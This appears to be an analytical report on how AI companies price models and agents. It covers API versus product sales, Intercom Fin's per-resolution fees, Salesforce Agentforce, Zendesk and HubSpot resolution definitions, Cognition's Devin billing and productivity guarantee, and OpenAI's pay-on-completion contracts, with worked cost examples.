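The main risk is that customers stop trusting the supplier and protect themselves in ways that may leave it with a stronger competitor. A company that builds on the Claude API has to consider that Anthropic might copy its product and sell it for less than the tokens cost, so it has good reason to support several models, develop its own or accept an offer from a larger owner. Cursor did all three. It released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025, and ten months later it belonged to a company that had its own model competing with Claude and GPT.

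### Selling through the API or selling a product

A model company can spend less on winning and supporting customers when it sells through an API than when it sells a finished product. One contract with Cursor reaches a very large number of developers, and Cursor handles their complaints and payments, whereas ChatGPT needs a website, apps, customer support and an expensive free version. But the API company depends on a small number of large buyers who can negotiate, compare suppliers and switch.

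The company that owns the product learns more about its users than the company that supplies the model. When a programmer uses Claude through Cursor, Anthropic receives the request and returns code, but only Cursor can easily tell whether the programmer kept the code, deleted it or rewrote half of it. Anthropic gets some of this information when programmers use its own product, Claude Code.

SemiAnalysis's estimates, the best recent figures, put subscriptions at 10 to 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that Anthropic makes most of its money by the token. But the estimates divide revenue by how customers pay, not by whether they buy API access or a finished product. A business that uses Claude Code pays a small fee for access and then pays for its tokens, so much of its spending may count as usage revenue even though it bought an Anthropic product.

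Claude Code's revenue gives a rough idea of the overlap. Anthropic put its total annualised revenue at $14 billion in February, and Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion of that, or about 18 percent. Much of the remainder came from companies that use Claude inside their own software. Claude Code's share has probably changed since then, because both figures have been growing very fast.

### Can an independent product survive?

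An independent product can send each job to whichever model does it best for the price, while Anthropic will naturally steer people to Claude. A programmer who runs 20 of the long sessions above in a month would pay about $109 to run them all on Opus 5.5. If 14 are easy enough for Sonnet 5.5, the bill falls to about $71, a saving of 35 percent. The saving would be larger if some of the work could go to an even cheaper model from another company.

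Someone has to decide which jobs are easy, and a wrong guess costs money. If Sonnet fails at a job and Opus has to redo it, the programmer pays $8.14 for both sessions instead of $5.43 for Opus alone. Trying Sonnet first is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least half the time, not counting the time the programmer spends finding out. A company with millions of sessions across several suppliers' models should choose better than any one customer.

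Who benefits from routing depends on how the product is priced. A reseller that charges a flat fee keeps the $38 saved. One that sells credits at list price passes the saving on to the customer and loses its margin on those tokens, so it earns less by routing well. Copilot's credits have this problem. To profit from routing, an independent product has to charge for something other than tokens or set its own credit rates.

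Independents also benefit because programmers can switch tools easily. In April 2026, Cursor released a version that could run agents from several companies at once, according to The Information. After the renaming, Grok Build's terminal version could import settings from Claude Code and continue sessions begun in Claude Code or Codex, 凤凰网 reported. Programmers who can move unfinished work between tools have less reason to stay with one model company.

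But easy switching also makes it easier for customers to leave the independent product, and the product may be getting easier to copy. 凤凰网 also reported that a small team using AI agents rewrote Grok Build's agent window in weeks instead of the months they had expected. A rival could presumably build a similar window with the same help.

IDC compares the two approaches but leaves the outcome open. A company that designs a model and its tool together may get better performance, while an independent tool offers more choice but depends on its suppliers' decisions about access and price. Cursor's growth shows that developers valued the choice, but Cursor sold itself before it was clear whether an independent company could make money from offering it.

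Open models make resellers less dependent on suppliers, since no supplier can withdraw a model that a reseller has already downloaded. A reseller that runs an open model on its own chips pays the serving cost instead of the list price, so its economics are much closer to a model company's. It also has to pay for those chips when they are idle.

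## Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce: charging for resolved requests

GitHub passed the cost of agents on to its customers, while Intercom, which makes customer support software, took on the cost itself. Since 2023 it has sold Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from the public on behalf of a business, and it charges the business 99 cents for each request Fin resolves. If Fin fails and a member of staff has to take over, the business usually pays nothing. Below, "buyer" means the business that pays for Fin, and "customer" means the person asking the question.

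Intercom used to charge for each support worker who used its software, but Fin answers questions by itself, so there is no worker to charge for. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Chargebee, a billing software company, that Intercom asked buyers about charging for each conversation, and that they disliked paying for an untested agent while still paying staff to handle whatever it couldn't. Intercom could charge for each resolved request instead because it had recorded resolutions for years before Fin existed.

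Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, changed how it charged for its own agent product, Agentforce, several times. In June 2026, it agreed to buy Intercom, which had just renamed itself Fin, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). It completed the purchase in September and now owns both products.

### What Fin charges for

Under its published billing rules, Intercom counts a request as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. When a business uses Fin with another company's support software, 24 hours without a reply from the customer counts as an assumed resolution. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. It charges at most once per conversation, however many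 questions the customer asks.

| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer replies "that helped" | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and never replies | $0.99 |
| Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a member of staff | $0.99 |
| Fin answers a caller's question, and the caller then hangs up or is cut off | $1.99 |
| Fin decides that a sales prospect meets the buyer's criteria and books a call | $9.99 |
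| Fin decides that the prospect doesn't meet them | $0.99 |
| Fin can't answer and passes the customer to staff | free |
| Fin asks the customer to clarify and gets no reply | free |

Intercom later began charging for handing a customer to staff. O'Reilly had pointed out that Fin did a lot of useful work, such as gathering information, that Intercom couldn't charge for because a person finished the job. Intercom then replaced "resolutions" with the broader term "outcomes", which includes handoffs that the buyer has planned.

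Intercom usually doesn't charge for a conversation if the customer asks for a person. But a buyer can set Fin to collect details before it passes the customer on, and if the customer stops replying without giving those details, Intercom still bills a resolution.

Small buyers can pay much more than 99 cents per resolution. When used with another company's support software, Fin costs at least $49 a month. That covers 50 resolutions, and unused ones expire, so a shop that needs only five in a month pays $9.80 for each.

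### Resolution rates and revenue

Fin resolves a much larger share of conversations than it used to, though accounts of its starting rate differ. Poyar, who writes a newsletter on pricing, put it at roughly 25 percent. In October 2025, Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said in *The Customer Service Revolution*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that the rate had risen from about 35 percent at launch to about 65 percent. When Salesforce completed the purchase, it reported an average of 76 percent.

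Resolution rates vary widely between buyers. Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, said on the same podcast that some had rates of 80% or more, typically where customers ask a narrow range of questions. All these figures include assumed resolutions.

Sacra's *Netomi Must Prove Superior ROI* says that Fin resolves almost 2 million queries a week and brings in more than $100 million a year. The two figures agree, since 2 million resolutions a week at 99 cents each come to about $103 million a year. In March, TBPN Digest (2026) reported that revenue was approaching $100 million from 8,000 customers.

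### Who pays for the failures

Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, say that Intercom set the price at 99 cents per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21. People at Intercom have confirmed the loss, but the exact figure is less certain because, as Rike and Buchanan note, the company has never published its cost per resolution. According to TBPN Digest's *Eoghan McCabe on Intercom's AI agent Fin* (2025), McCabe put it at around $1.20. Tommy Bettles, who runs Intercom's financial planning, told Chargebee that Fin was "margin negative" at launch.

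Intercom may once have expected a higher cost. An employee told a customer on the company's forum that an early price of $1.90 per resolution was "at cost", and attributed it to the expense of GPT-4.

Intercom pays to run the model in every conversation that Fin joins, whether or not Fin succeeds:

cost per resolution = cost of one attempt ÷ resolution rate

This is the cost-per-task formula that a buyer of tokens would use, but here the seller pays for the failures. Suppose an attempt costs 40 cents:

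| Resolution rate | Cost per resolution | Profit per resolution | Profit per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | $1.21 | –$0.22 | –$73 |
| 40.4% | $0.99 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $0.67 | $0.32 | $194 |
| 76% | $0.53 | $0.46 | $352 |

The 40 cents is an illustration, but it is close to the 42 cents an attempt calculated from the launch figures of a $1.20 cost per resolution and a 35 percent resolution rate.

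With these numbers, Intercom loses money until Fin resolves about two in five conversations. After that, each extra percentage point in the resolution rate brings in $9.90 per thousand conversations at no extra cost. If Fin resolves 2 million queries a week at a rate of 67 percent, it handles about 3 million conversations a week, and one more point is worth about $1.5 million a year. This explains why Reid's team runs tests large enough to detect a change of a tenth of a point.

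Reid said that better models from other companies accounted for only a couple of the 30 points gained by late 2025. Most of the rest came from Intercom's changes to how Fin searches a buyer's help articles, ranks what it finds and phrases its instructions to the model. A company selling tokens would have left that work to its customers.

Attempts to resolve requests have also become cheaper. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom spent $250,000 a month on a general-purpose GPT model to summarise each question for Fin, and saved almost all of that by switching to a small open model it had trained for the task.

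McCabe now says that Fin's margins are like those of ordinary software. If that means a margin of 80 percent, each resolution costs about 20 cents, and each attempt costs about 15 cents at a 76 percent resolution rate. Those costs are plausible, but he hasn't given any figures.

The price for chat and email has stayed at 99 cents, so Intercom has kept these savings. Buyers have gained because Fin resolves more of their questions.

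How much a buyer saves depends on what would have happened without Fin. McCabe has put the full cost of having a person resolve a request at $26. But he also said that many companies use Fin to help customers who previously got no support, and in those cases the 99 cents is a new expense.

Intercom also bears the risk that costs rise. Rike and Buchanan cite a forecast by Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution in customer service by 2030. As at Uber, costs could rise even while token prices fall, if agents use more tokens. A seller charging 99 cents would then have to raise its price or lose money again.

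### How Agentforce changed its unit

Salesforce launched Agentforce in late 2024 at $2 per conversation. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* explains that a conversation meant a 24-hour session, however much the agent did in it. The price was easy to understand, but buyers also paid for conversations that Agentforce failed to resolve. If it resolved 60 percent of them, each resolved conversation cost $3.33. A quick password reset also cost as much as a long billing dispute.

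In May 2025, Salesforce added Flex Credits, which charge for each action the agent takes. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) lists the rates as $500 per 100,000 credits and 20 credits per standard action, which comes to 10 cents an action. A password reset that takes three actions costs 30 cents, and a dispute that takes thirty costs $3. Flex Credits cost less than the old pricing for any conversation with fewer than twenty actions.

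Flex Credits moved Agentforce closer to charging for usage, because the buyer pays for each action an agent takes, even if the agent takes thirty and still fails. Salesforce says the credits align costs with "the business value your AI agents create", Morgan reports in *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*. They do suit a buyer whose jobs vary a lot in size.

Late in 2025, Salesforce began offering Agentforce for $125 per user per month. That equals 1,250 actions a month at 10 cents each, or about 60 each working day. This fee is the easiest of the options to budget for and the least tied to results. It makes most sense when the agent helps a company's own staff, because the company knows how many staff it has.

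More recently, Salesforce introduced Help Agent, which it bills by the resolution. Morgan connects this to buyers' doubts about whether AI is worth the money, and to the success of Sierra, a start-up founded by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Sierra charges for a case only if its agent handles it without passing the customer to a person. Sierra reportedly reached $100 million in annualised revenue within seven quarters. McCabe has said that Salesforce called him to ask how charging by the resolution was going before it adopted something similar.

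Salesforce still sells Agentforce in all four ways. Settling on one would be hard because the company also sells agents for sales, marketing and office messaging, where there is often no clear point at which a job has succeeded or failed.

This range probably helps sales, since buyers can choose the pricing they find easiest to justify. MarTech's *Salesforce acquires Fin, formerly known as Intercom* (2026) put Agentforce's annualised revenue at $1.2 billion in the first quarter of Salesforce's 2027 financial year. That total covers several kinds of agent and several ways of paying, so it is weak evidence of demand for outcome pricing.

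### The same word with different rules

Companies that charge for a "resolved" conversation don't all mean the same thing by it:

| | Price | What counts as a result | How the seller interprets silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Fin answers and the customer asks for no more help, or Fin completes a planned handoff | Resolved, after 24 hours on other companies' support software |
| Zendesk | About $2, or $1.50 with a volume commitment | The agent deals with the issue without staff | Provisionally resolved after up to 72 hours, then checked by a second AI model |
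| HubSpot | $0.50 | The agent finishes the conversation without passing it to staff | Resolved after up to 72 hours |

For Help Agent, Salesforce bills only when the agent resolves the issue without human intervention.

Zendesk charges up to four times as much as HubSpot, but it doesn't bill for some conversations that HubSpot might, so a buyer can't tell from the headline prices which costs less per customer helped. The buyer would have to run both on the same questions to find out.

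In April 2026, HubSpot went from charging $1 for every conversation its agent handled to charging $0.50 for each one it resolved. This cut bills by more than half, because customers no longer pay for unresolved conversations. If the agent resolves 60 percent of 1,000 conversations, the bill falls from $1,000 to $300. HubSpot also charges $1 for each sales lead that another of its agents recommends. That charge is much less closely tied to results, because HubSpot gets paid even if the lead never buys anything.

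Zendesk relies most on an AI judge. *At Relate 2026, Zendesk Launches AI Agents Priced on Resolutions, Not Seats* (Nicastro, 2026) reported in May that the company would bill only for verified resolutions. Intercom considered a similar method before it launched Fin. According to Sequence, buyers objected to a potentially biased observer deciding their monthly bill.

A buyer can easily check whether a customer stayed silent for 24 hours, but silence is weak evidence that the customer got help. A second model can read the transcript and reject a useless answer, but the buyer then has to trust a model that the seller built and runs. Running that model also costs money, which the seller has to recover through the price.

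### The customer who gives up

The Pricing Conundrum uses an invented example of an online furniture shop that pays $2 for each resolved issue. One customer stops writing because the answer was useful, and another gives up and buys from a competitor. The AI check may count both conversations as resolved, in which case the shop pays $2 for each.

Fin has the same problem. Intercom states in its rules that the buyer pays if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer. Fin should hand the customer to staff for free if it detects the frustration, but some people leave without showing any. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that buyers pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which is much stricter than the actual rule.

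Suppose Fin takes part in 1,000 conversations and Intercom bills for 670 of them as resolved, but 100 of those customers had given up. The buyer pays $663 for 570 real resolutions, or $1.16 each instead of 99 cents, and overpays by $99. If ten of the 100 customers stop buying from it, and each was worth $50 in profit, the buyer loses another $500 that doesn't appear on any invoice. It may not notice, because its reports show a resolution rate of 67 percent when the real one is 57 percent.

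Cancelling the charge when a customer returns to the same conversation solves only part of the problem, because it probably misses customers who phone instead or complain on social media.

Human support agents also close tickets too early. McCabe said Intercom's research found that only 65 percent of the tickets agents had marked as resolved really were. A buyer comparing Fin with its staff should therefore check both the same way, for example by asking a sample of customers a week later whether they still have the problem.

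### How each side can game the definition

The seller defines what counts as a resolved request, so it has the most opportunities to increase the bill. It can shorten the period of silence, make it harder to reach a person, or add new kinds of billable result. Fin's sales prices also give Intercom an incentive to accept more prospects, because it earns $9.99 when Fin accepts one and 99 cents when Fin turns one away. The buyer sets the criteria, but Fin decides whether each prospect meets them. There is no evidence that Intercom has biased these decisions, but a buyer with vague criteria would find it hard to tell.

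A seller can also save money by putting less effort into each request. Suppose an extra search of the buyer's documents costs 5 cents. Intercom earns 99 cents from a resolution, so the search pays for itself only if it raises the chance of one by about 5 percentage points. If a failed conversation costs the buyer $5 of staff time, the search is worth making when it adds just 1 point. The seller will therefore skip searches that add between 1 and 5 points, even though the buyer would gladly have paid for them.

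Bonusly, an Intercom customer, wanted Fin to search Bonusly's code several times before answering a product question, as the company's own internal agent did. Fin searched only once, regardless of its instructions. Bonusly suggested that charging per resolved request might be the reason, but also that Intercom might want to keep replies fast. The example doesn't show which explanation is right.

Outcome pricing still gives the seller a better reason to try than a flat fee, under which extra work only adds to its costs.

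Buyers can also exploit the pricing rules. Intercom charges 99 cents when Fin hands a customer to staff on a procedure's instructions, but nothing when it does so under a general escalation rule. A buyer could pay less for much the same service by moving some of its handoff instructions from procedures to general rules.

If Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, Intercom still charges even if a member of staff then joins the conversation or closes it manually. Otherwise a buyer could avoid paying by having an employee type "thanks for contacting us" at the end of every successful conversation.

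When buyer and seller disagree about whether a request was resolved, the seller is in the stronger position because it keeps the count. *Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) compares the seller to a referee on the payroll, since it is paid for the results it certifies. Intercom lets buyers look up every conversation it billed, whereas buyers of hidden reasoning tokens can't inspect what they were billed for. But Intercom's billing rules don't provide for an independent person to settle disputes.

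A buyer can check the count without much effort. Suppose it pays for 10,000 resolutions a month, or $9,900. Reading a random sample of 100 transcripts, at two minutes each, takes a little over three hours. If 20 turn out to be failures, the true failure rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent, which is precise enough for the buyer to dispute the price. Reading transcripts won't identify every customer who left unhappy, so a short survey would also help.

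### Where a fee per result works

Outcome pricing works best when results are frequent, easy to observe and easy to attribute to the product. Customer support does well on all three, which is probably why outcome pricing caught on there first.

The buyer and seller both need to be able to observe the result with reasonable effort. They can easily see whether a customer asked for a person, but it is much harder to tell whether the customer is happy. Sellers therefore charge when the customer doesn't ask for a person, and hope this usually means the customer is happy.

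The result must also be clearly due to the seller's work. If Fin answers a question and nobody else takes part, the resolution is due to Fin. Credit is harder to assign when an agent recommends a lead and a salesperson spends three months closing the deal. Charging per resolution also earns the seller nothing for preventing questions. If Intercom's data showed that a confusing returns page caused a quarter of a shop's questions, fixing the page would help the shop but reduce Intercom's revenue.

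A seller can manage the risk of charging by result when results are frequent. If Fin has a 60 percent chance of resolving each of 10,000 separate conversations, the total will almost always be within 100 of 6,000. If an agent takes on ten large projects with the same chance of success, it could easily finish as few as four or as many as eight, and the seller would have to charge extra for that risk or refuse the work. Frequent results also make it worth taking the time to define a result, because the two sides can use the definition thousands of times.

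More generally, the venture capital firm a16z argues that companies should charge for the highest layer of value that they can "reliably measure, attribute, and defend". Under this rule, a company that sells access to a model charges for tokens, one that turns models into useful work charges credits for recognisable pieces of that work, and one that delivers a clear business result charges for the result.

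The advice is in a16z's interest because, as the firm points out, the companies it invests in can keep part of the savings from falling model costs if their customers pay for work rather than computing. The advice may still be right, and the cases here provide a rough test of it.

Fin fits the rule well, because a resolution is about as close to value as Intercom can measure, and charging for it won over buyers who wouldn't have paid for attempts. But the rule explains why Intercom charges per resolution better than it explains the price. Intercom charges less than 4 percent of the $26 that McCabe says a human resolution costs, and HubSpot charges about half of Intercom's price for a similar result. Competition seems to affect the price far more than value does.

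Agentforce fits a16z's rule less well. Salesforce first charged per conversation, then per action, a smaller unit, and only later offered pricing per resolution. It still sells all three options for customer support, where, under the rule, it would charge only for resolutions.

The clearest evidence against the rule comes from Decagon, which sells support agents and lets buyers choose how to pay. Rike and Buchanan report that, according to Decagon, the vast majority choose to pay per conversation. Most customers prefer this even though Decagon can measure the results. The rule is a useful guide to where outcome pricing is possible, but it leaves out what buyers want and whether they trust the seller's count.

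### Why many buyers still prefer a meter

Outcome pricing is growing from a small base. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 23 percent of companies building AI products used it, up from 18 percent six months earlier. They also cite Gartner analyst Tom Coshow, who says that 13 percent of sellers' service agreements use it. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures revenue from outcome pricing, since a company may offer it to only a few customers. Model companies have started to offer it too. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI gives some large customers the option.

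Uptake has been slow partly because the bill grows as the agent gets better. A company with 10,000 conversations a month pays Fin $3,465 at a 35 percent resolution rate and $7,524 at 76 percent, with the same price per resolution and the same number of customers. The company is getting more for its money, because its staff now handle 2,400 conversations instead of 6,500. But the person who set the software budget has overspent, and any savings on staff may show up in someone else's budget or not at all.

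Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, told Chargebee that predictability was "getting in the way of usage". The company responded with free trials, which let buyers estimate their resolution rate, and yearly pools of resolutions, which let a shop use more at Christmas. Buyers who exceed their pool keep the same discount. Buyers can also set a hard limit on spending, though it is most likely to take effect in the busiest weeks, when the agent is most useful.

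Zendesk went further in November 2026 by introducing plans with no seat fees, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026). Buyers set an "Outcome Budget" and pay for eligible results, which Zendesk still evaluates itself.

Paying by usage can also be cheaper for buyers whose customers ask easy questions. Suppose a seller lets buyers choose between paying 60 cents per conversation and 99 cents per resolution. Paying per conversation costs less if the agent resolves more than about 61 percent of conversations. At 90 percent, the buyer pays about 67 cents per resolution instead of 99.

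Some of that success comes from the buyer's own work. Reid said resolution rates vary between buyers partly because some have worked hard to improve their help articles. Under an outcome fee, a buyer who rewrites a bad article pays Intercom for every extra question Fin can then answer. Under a fee per conversation, the rewrite would not raise the buyer's bill.

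## Devin: an AI sold as an engineer and billed by usage

Fin's buyers pay for a result, while Devin's pay for usage, even though Cognition, a start-up founded in 2024, sells the coding agent as a colleague. In March 2024 it introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer, able to turn a plain-language request into working code. A year later, Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025) invited customers to "Hire Devin". In December 2026, Cognition (2026) was promoting agents that act as "a team of coworkers", each looking after a whole area of a company's software.

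### From $500 a month to $20

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month per team, with no limit on the number of users, according to Cognition's *Devin is now generally available* (2024). Charging for the agent rather than its users suited the idea of hiring one more engineer. But the fee bought a limited amount of work, which Cognition measured in its own credits, called agent compute units (ACUs). The plan included 250 ACUs, or $2 each. SiliconANGLE's *Cognition AI launches revamped coding assistant Devin 2.0* (2025) equated one ACU with about 15 minutes of active work, so the plan covered roughly 62 hours a month at $8 an hour.

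According to Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), the price put off many users, and Devin completed only 3 of 20 real engineering tasks in an early independent test. In April 2025 Cognition cut the entry price to $20, which customers spent on ACUs at $2.25 each, slightly more per unit than before. VentureBeat reported Cognition's claim that the new version completed 83 percent more junior-level tasks per ACU, which would mean the price per task fell by about 39 percent.

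Cognition changed its plans again a year later, in Cognition's *New self-serve plans for Devin* (2026):

| | December 2024 | April 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest paid option | $500 a month | $20, then pay as you go | $20 a month |
| Price for a team | $500 a month | $500 a month | at least $80 a month |
| What uses up the allowance | ACUs at $2 | ACUs at $2 to $2.25 | tokens, at a rate that depends on the model |

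Large companies still buy ACUs at negotiated rates. On the team plan, Cognition now charges $40 a month for each regular user, while occasional users pay nothing and draw on shared credits. GitHub sells Copilot in a similar way. Team members can also run two sessions at a time for free on Cognition's own model, and individual subscribers can pay for GPT models through their ChatGPT plans.

Cognition doesn't charge while Devin waits for tests or for a reply, whereas an hourly engineer gets paid while tests run. Time on the virtual machine is a small part of the bill, so the buyer mostly pays for the model's work.

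### Revenue and cash

Cognition's annualised revenue was $1 million in September 2024 and $73 million in June 2025, according to Sacra. Cognition then bought what remained of Windsurf, a coding tool, so later figures include revenue from Windsurf's seats as well as from Devin. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) reported that annualised revenue grew from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in September, and by December the figure was over $1.4 billion.

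Cognition has announced its revenue but not its costs. In August, The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* described its cash use as high. Since May, Cognition has raised more than $6 billion, over four times its current annualised revenue, though it may not have spent much of the money yet. It pays model companies for many of the tokens Devin uses, and it sends staff to work inside large customers, where they choose projects and train engineers to use Devin.

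### What the contract promises

Under Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), its standard contract for large customers, the buyer has to check whether Devin's work is fit for use. Cognition accepts no liability if the buyer doesn't review that work. The company provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise that the code will work or be secure.

Suppose a customer pays Cognition $120,000 a year and loses $500,000 in sales because of a bug Devin wrote. The contract excludes lost revenue and the cost of replacement services. For most other claims, the customer could recover at most the $120,000 it paid over the previous twelve months. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or fraud, and Cognition will defend customers against claims that its service infringes patents or copyrights. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025) gave customers who signed up online less protection,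 capping liability at six months' fees and making most payments non-refundable.

The contract also rules out an employer-employee relationship, but that is a standard clause about the two companies and matters little here.

Buying Devin is more like employing someone than hiring a builder at a fixed price, because the buyer pays for the effort and bears the loss if the work fails, as an employer usually does when an employee makes an honest mistake. But an employed engineer is also expected to take care, notice problems nobody mentioned and remain responsible for the code afterwards. With Devin, one of the buyer's own engineers has to do that. In 2024 Cognition advised customers to give Devin tasks they knew how to do themselves, and to tell it how to check its work.

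### One bug fix

A seller that presents its product as a worker invites buyers to compare its price with a wage. If an attempt may fail, the most a buyer should pay for it is:

maximum price = (chance of success × cost of doing the job by hand) − cost of supervision

Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and would take two hours to fix a bug, or $200. With Devin, the engineer spends 10 minutes describing the bug and 20 minutes reviewing the fix, which costs $50. Cognition's documentation used to list finding and fixing a bug, and getting the fix through automated tests, as work for about one ACU, or $2.25. If failed attempts take as much supervision as successful ones, the results are:

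| Chance of success | Most a buyer should pay per attempt | Cost per finished fix at $2.25 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | –$20 | $348 |
| 25% | $0 | $209 |
| 50% | $50 | $105 |
| 80% | $110 | $65 |
| 100% | $150 | $52 |

With the 15 percent success rate from the early independent test, Devin wouldn't have been worth using on this bug even if it had been free. With an 80 percent success rate, it cuts the cost of a fix by about two-thirds.

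Devin's fee is 4 percent of the cost of an attempt. Doubling the fee would add $2.25, while halving the review time would save almost $17. Contrary Research says that AI coding assistants often move the bottleneck to testing and review, and a fully autonomous agent has the same problem as long as somebody has to approve its code. Cognition sells automated reviews at about $2 to $3 each. A review pays for itself if it saves the engineer two minutes without letting more bugs through.

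### Why Cognition can't charge $110

At an 80 percent success rate, each attempt by Devin would be worth up to $110 to this buyer, about 49 times what Cognition charged. But the buyer can also give the bug to Claude Code, Codex or Copilot. The twenty-call agent job described earlier costs $2.20 in tokens on Claude Fable 5.2, almost the same price as one ACU.

If Devin were the only agent on sale, a buyer would pay at most the wage. Because it has rivals, Cognition can charge extra only for what Devin does better. Saving five minutes of supervision compared with the next-best agent is worth about $8 to the buyer. If Devin has no advantage over its rivals, competition pushes the price down towards the serving cost, and sometimes below it, as with Cognition's free sessions.

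OpenAI once considered prices much closer to wages. In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to charge $2,000 a month for agents aimed at well-paid office workers, $10,000 for a software developer agent and up to $20,000 for one that could do PhD-level research. The developer agent's price would be two-thirds of the cost of an engineer at $15,000 a month.

OpenAI's public price lists haven't included agents at those prices. OpenAI sells Codex through ChatGPT plans and by the token, and its most expensive individual plan costs $500 a month. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, $10,000 would buy about 4,100 of the twenty-call jobs. A company can still spend $20,000 a month on one busy agent, but the bill depends on how much work the agent does. The company can also move that work to a cheaper model.

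### The productivity guarantee

In June 2026, Cognition tied part of its revenue to wages through a guarantee for large customers. In *AI should earn its keep*, chief executive Scott Wu (2026) promised that if Devin delivers less engineering value than the customer pays for, Cognition will make up the shortfall with up to $10 million of free usage.

Cognition calculates the value by having an AI model read each finished session and judge whether it was useful. If Devin proposed code changes and the customer accepted none of them, the session's value is zero. Otherwise the model estimates how long a human engineer would have needed, and Cognition converts the hours to dollars at the same hourly rate worldwide. If a customer uses $1 million of Devin in a year and Cognition values the work at $800,000, the customer gets $200,000 in credits.

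Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) compares the model's estimates for 233 sessions with those of the engineers who had used Devin. The correlation was 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, and about half the estimates were within a factor of two. Errors that large matter less over thousands of sessions because many cancel out. Some of the modelling choices favour the customer, such as the assumption that the human engineer already has the skills for the job. The model's total was also lower than the total the engineers reported.

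But Cognition also roughly doubles the model's raw estimates to match what engineers remembered or guessed, and some of those engineers knew they were talking to Cognition. If they exaggerated, the guarantee will be based on inflated numbers. It also doesn't deduct time spent fixing bugs found after the customer accepts the code.

The guarantee also compares the value of the work with Cognition's bill alone. Suppose Devin attempts 20 bugs like the one above and fixes three. Cognition would charge $45 and could count $600 of engineering value, which would meet the guarantee. But the customer would have spent $1,000 of its engineers' time on supervision, and so lost $445 overall. The single worldwide rate causes a similar problem where wages are low, because an hour saved there is worth less to the customer than Cognition counts.

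rokosbas, in *Devin Bills By The Hour*, argues that Cognition has started to sell engineering by the hour, which is possible because Devin finishes whole tasks, whereas autocomplete only helps a person who is still doing the job. This goes too far. Customers still pay for ACUs or tokens, and the hours only decide whether some customers get credits at the end of a yearly contract. It also leaves far more risk with the buyer than Fin's fee per resolved request, because a customer pays for each failed session unless the whole year's work falls short.

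### Wage budgets and software budgets

The argument for calling Devin an "AI employee" is that companies spend far more on staff than on software. Citi has given Devin to 14,000 engineers. At $15,000 a month each, that many engineers would cost about $2.5 billion a year, while software seats for them at $40 a month each would cost $6.7 million. A seller that earned 1 percent of the staff cost would make almost four times as much as one that sold a seat for every engineer.

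There is some evidence that Cognition reaches such budgets. The company says Devin helped Citi cut spending on technology vendors by 30 percent, a return of more than 20 times the cost. Some of the spending that was cut may have paid for labour, since vendor spending can include outside programmers as well as software. Infosys and Cognizant, which sell the work of large numbers of programmers, also use Devin to deliver projects, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places*.

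Even if Cognition is right about Citi's savings, it receives less than $5 for every $100 it saves the bank. By its chief executive's estimate, Intercom's fee is a similarly small share of what it costs for a person to resolve a customer's query. Being paid from a customer's wage budget therefore doesn't let a seller charge anything close to a wage.

Large customers also manage Devin more like metered software than like an employee. Administrators can set monthly budgets, and when a budget runs out, Cognition blocks new work until the next month unless someone raises the limit.

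Cognition has become more cautious about the label. Huxiu reports that the company now presents Devin as a way to hand off chores that programmers dislike, and Cognition says on its home page that its purpose is to expand what people can do, "not by replacing meaningful work". In Cognition's *Devin for Startups*, a customer says it has shipped about 3,000 code changes with Devin and saved around 20 months of engineering time. At 160 hours a month, that is just over an hour saved per change, so most were probably small jobs, which fits the description of Devin as a tool for chores.

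Cognition chose that testimonial, and its contract with large customers forbids them to publish benchmarks or performance information about Devin. Public evidence from those customers will therefore tend to be favourable. A buyer would learn more by running a trial on its own code and counting both the bill and the time its engineers spend supervising Devin.

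## OpenAI's pay-on-completion contracts: why a model company sells tokens and not the work itself

OpenAI has taken on more risk than Cognition by letting some of its largest customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. The Information reported this on 30 August 2026, after OpenAI had offered the option for some months without announcing it. 机器之心's *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes the information to one person with direct knowledge.

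TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* said that the customers, prices and terms were unknown. About a week later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes, according to Hu's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Her remark makes the story more credible, but she gave no details, and none had emerged by early December. Outsiders don't know who decides whether a task is complete, whether customers also pay a minimum fee, or how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from these contracts.

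### What the risk costs OpenAI

Under these contracts, OpenAI pays for failed attempts, as Intercom does with Fin, but each failure costs OpenAI less because it doesn't have to buy the tokens. In the Fin example, each attempt cost 40 cents and the fee was 99 cents, so the seller broke even at a success rate of about 40 percent. If the 40 cents is the list price of the tokens and OpenAI's serving cost is a quarter of that, OpenAI breaks even at about 10 percent.

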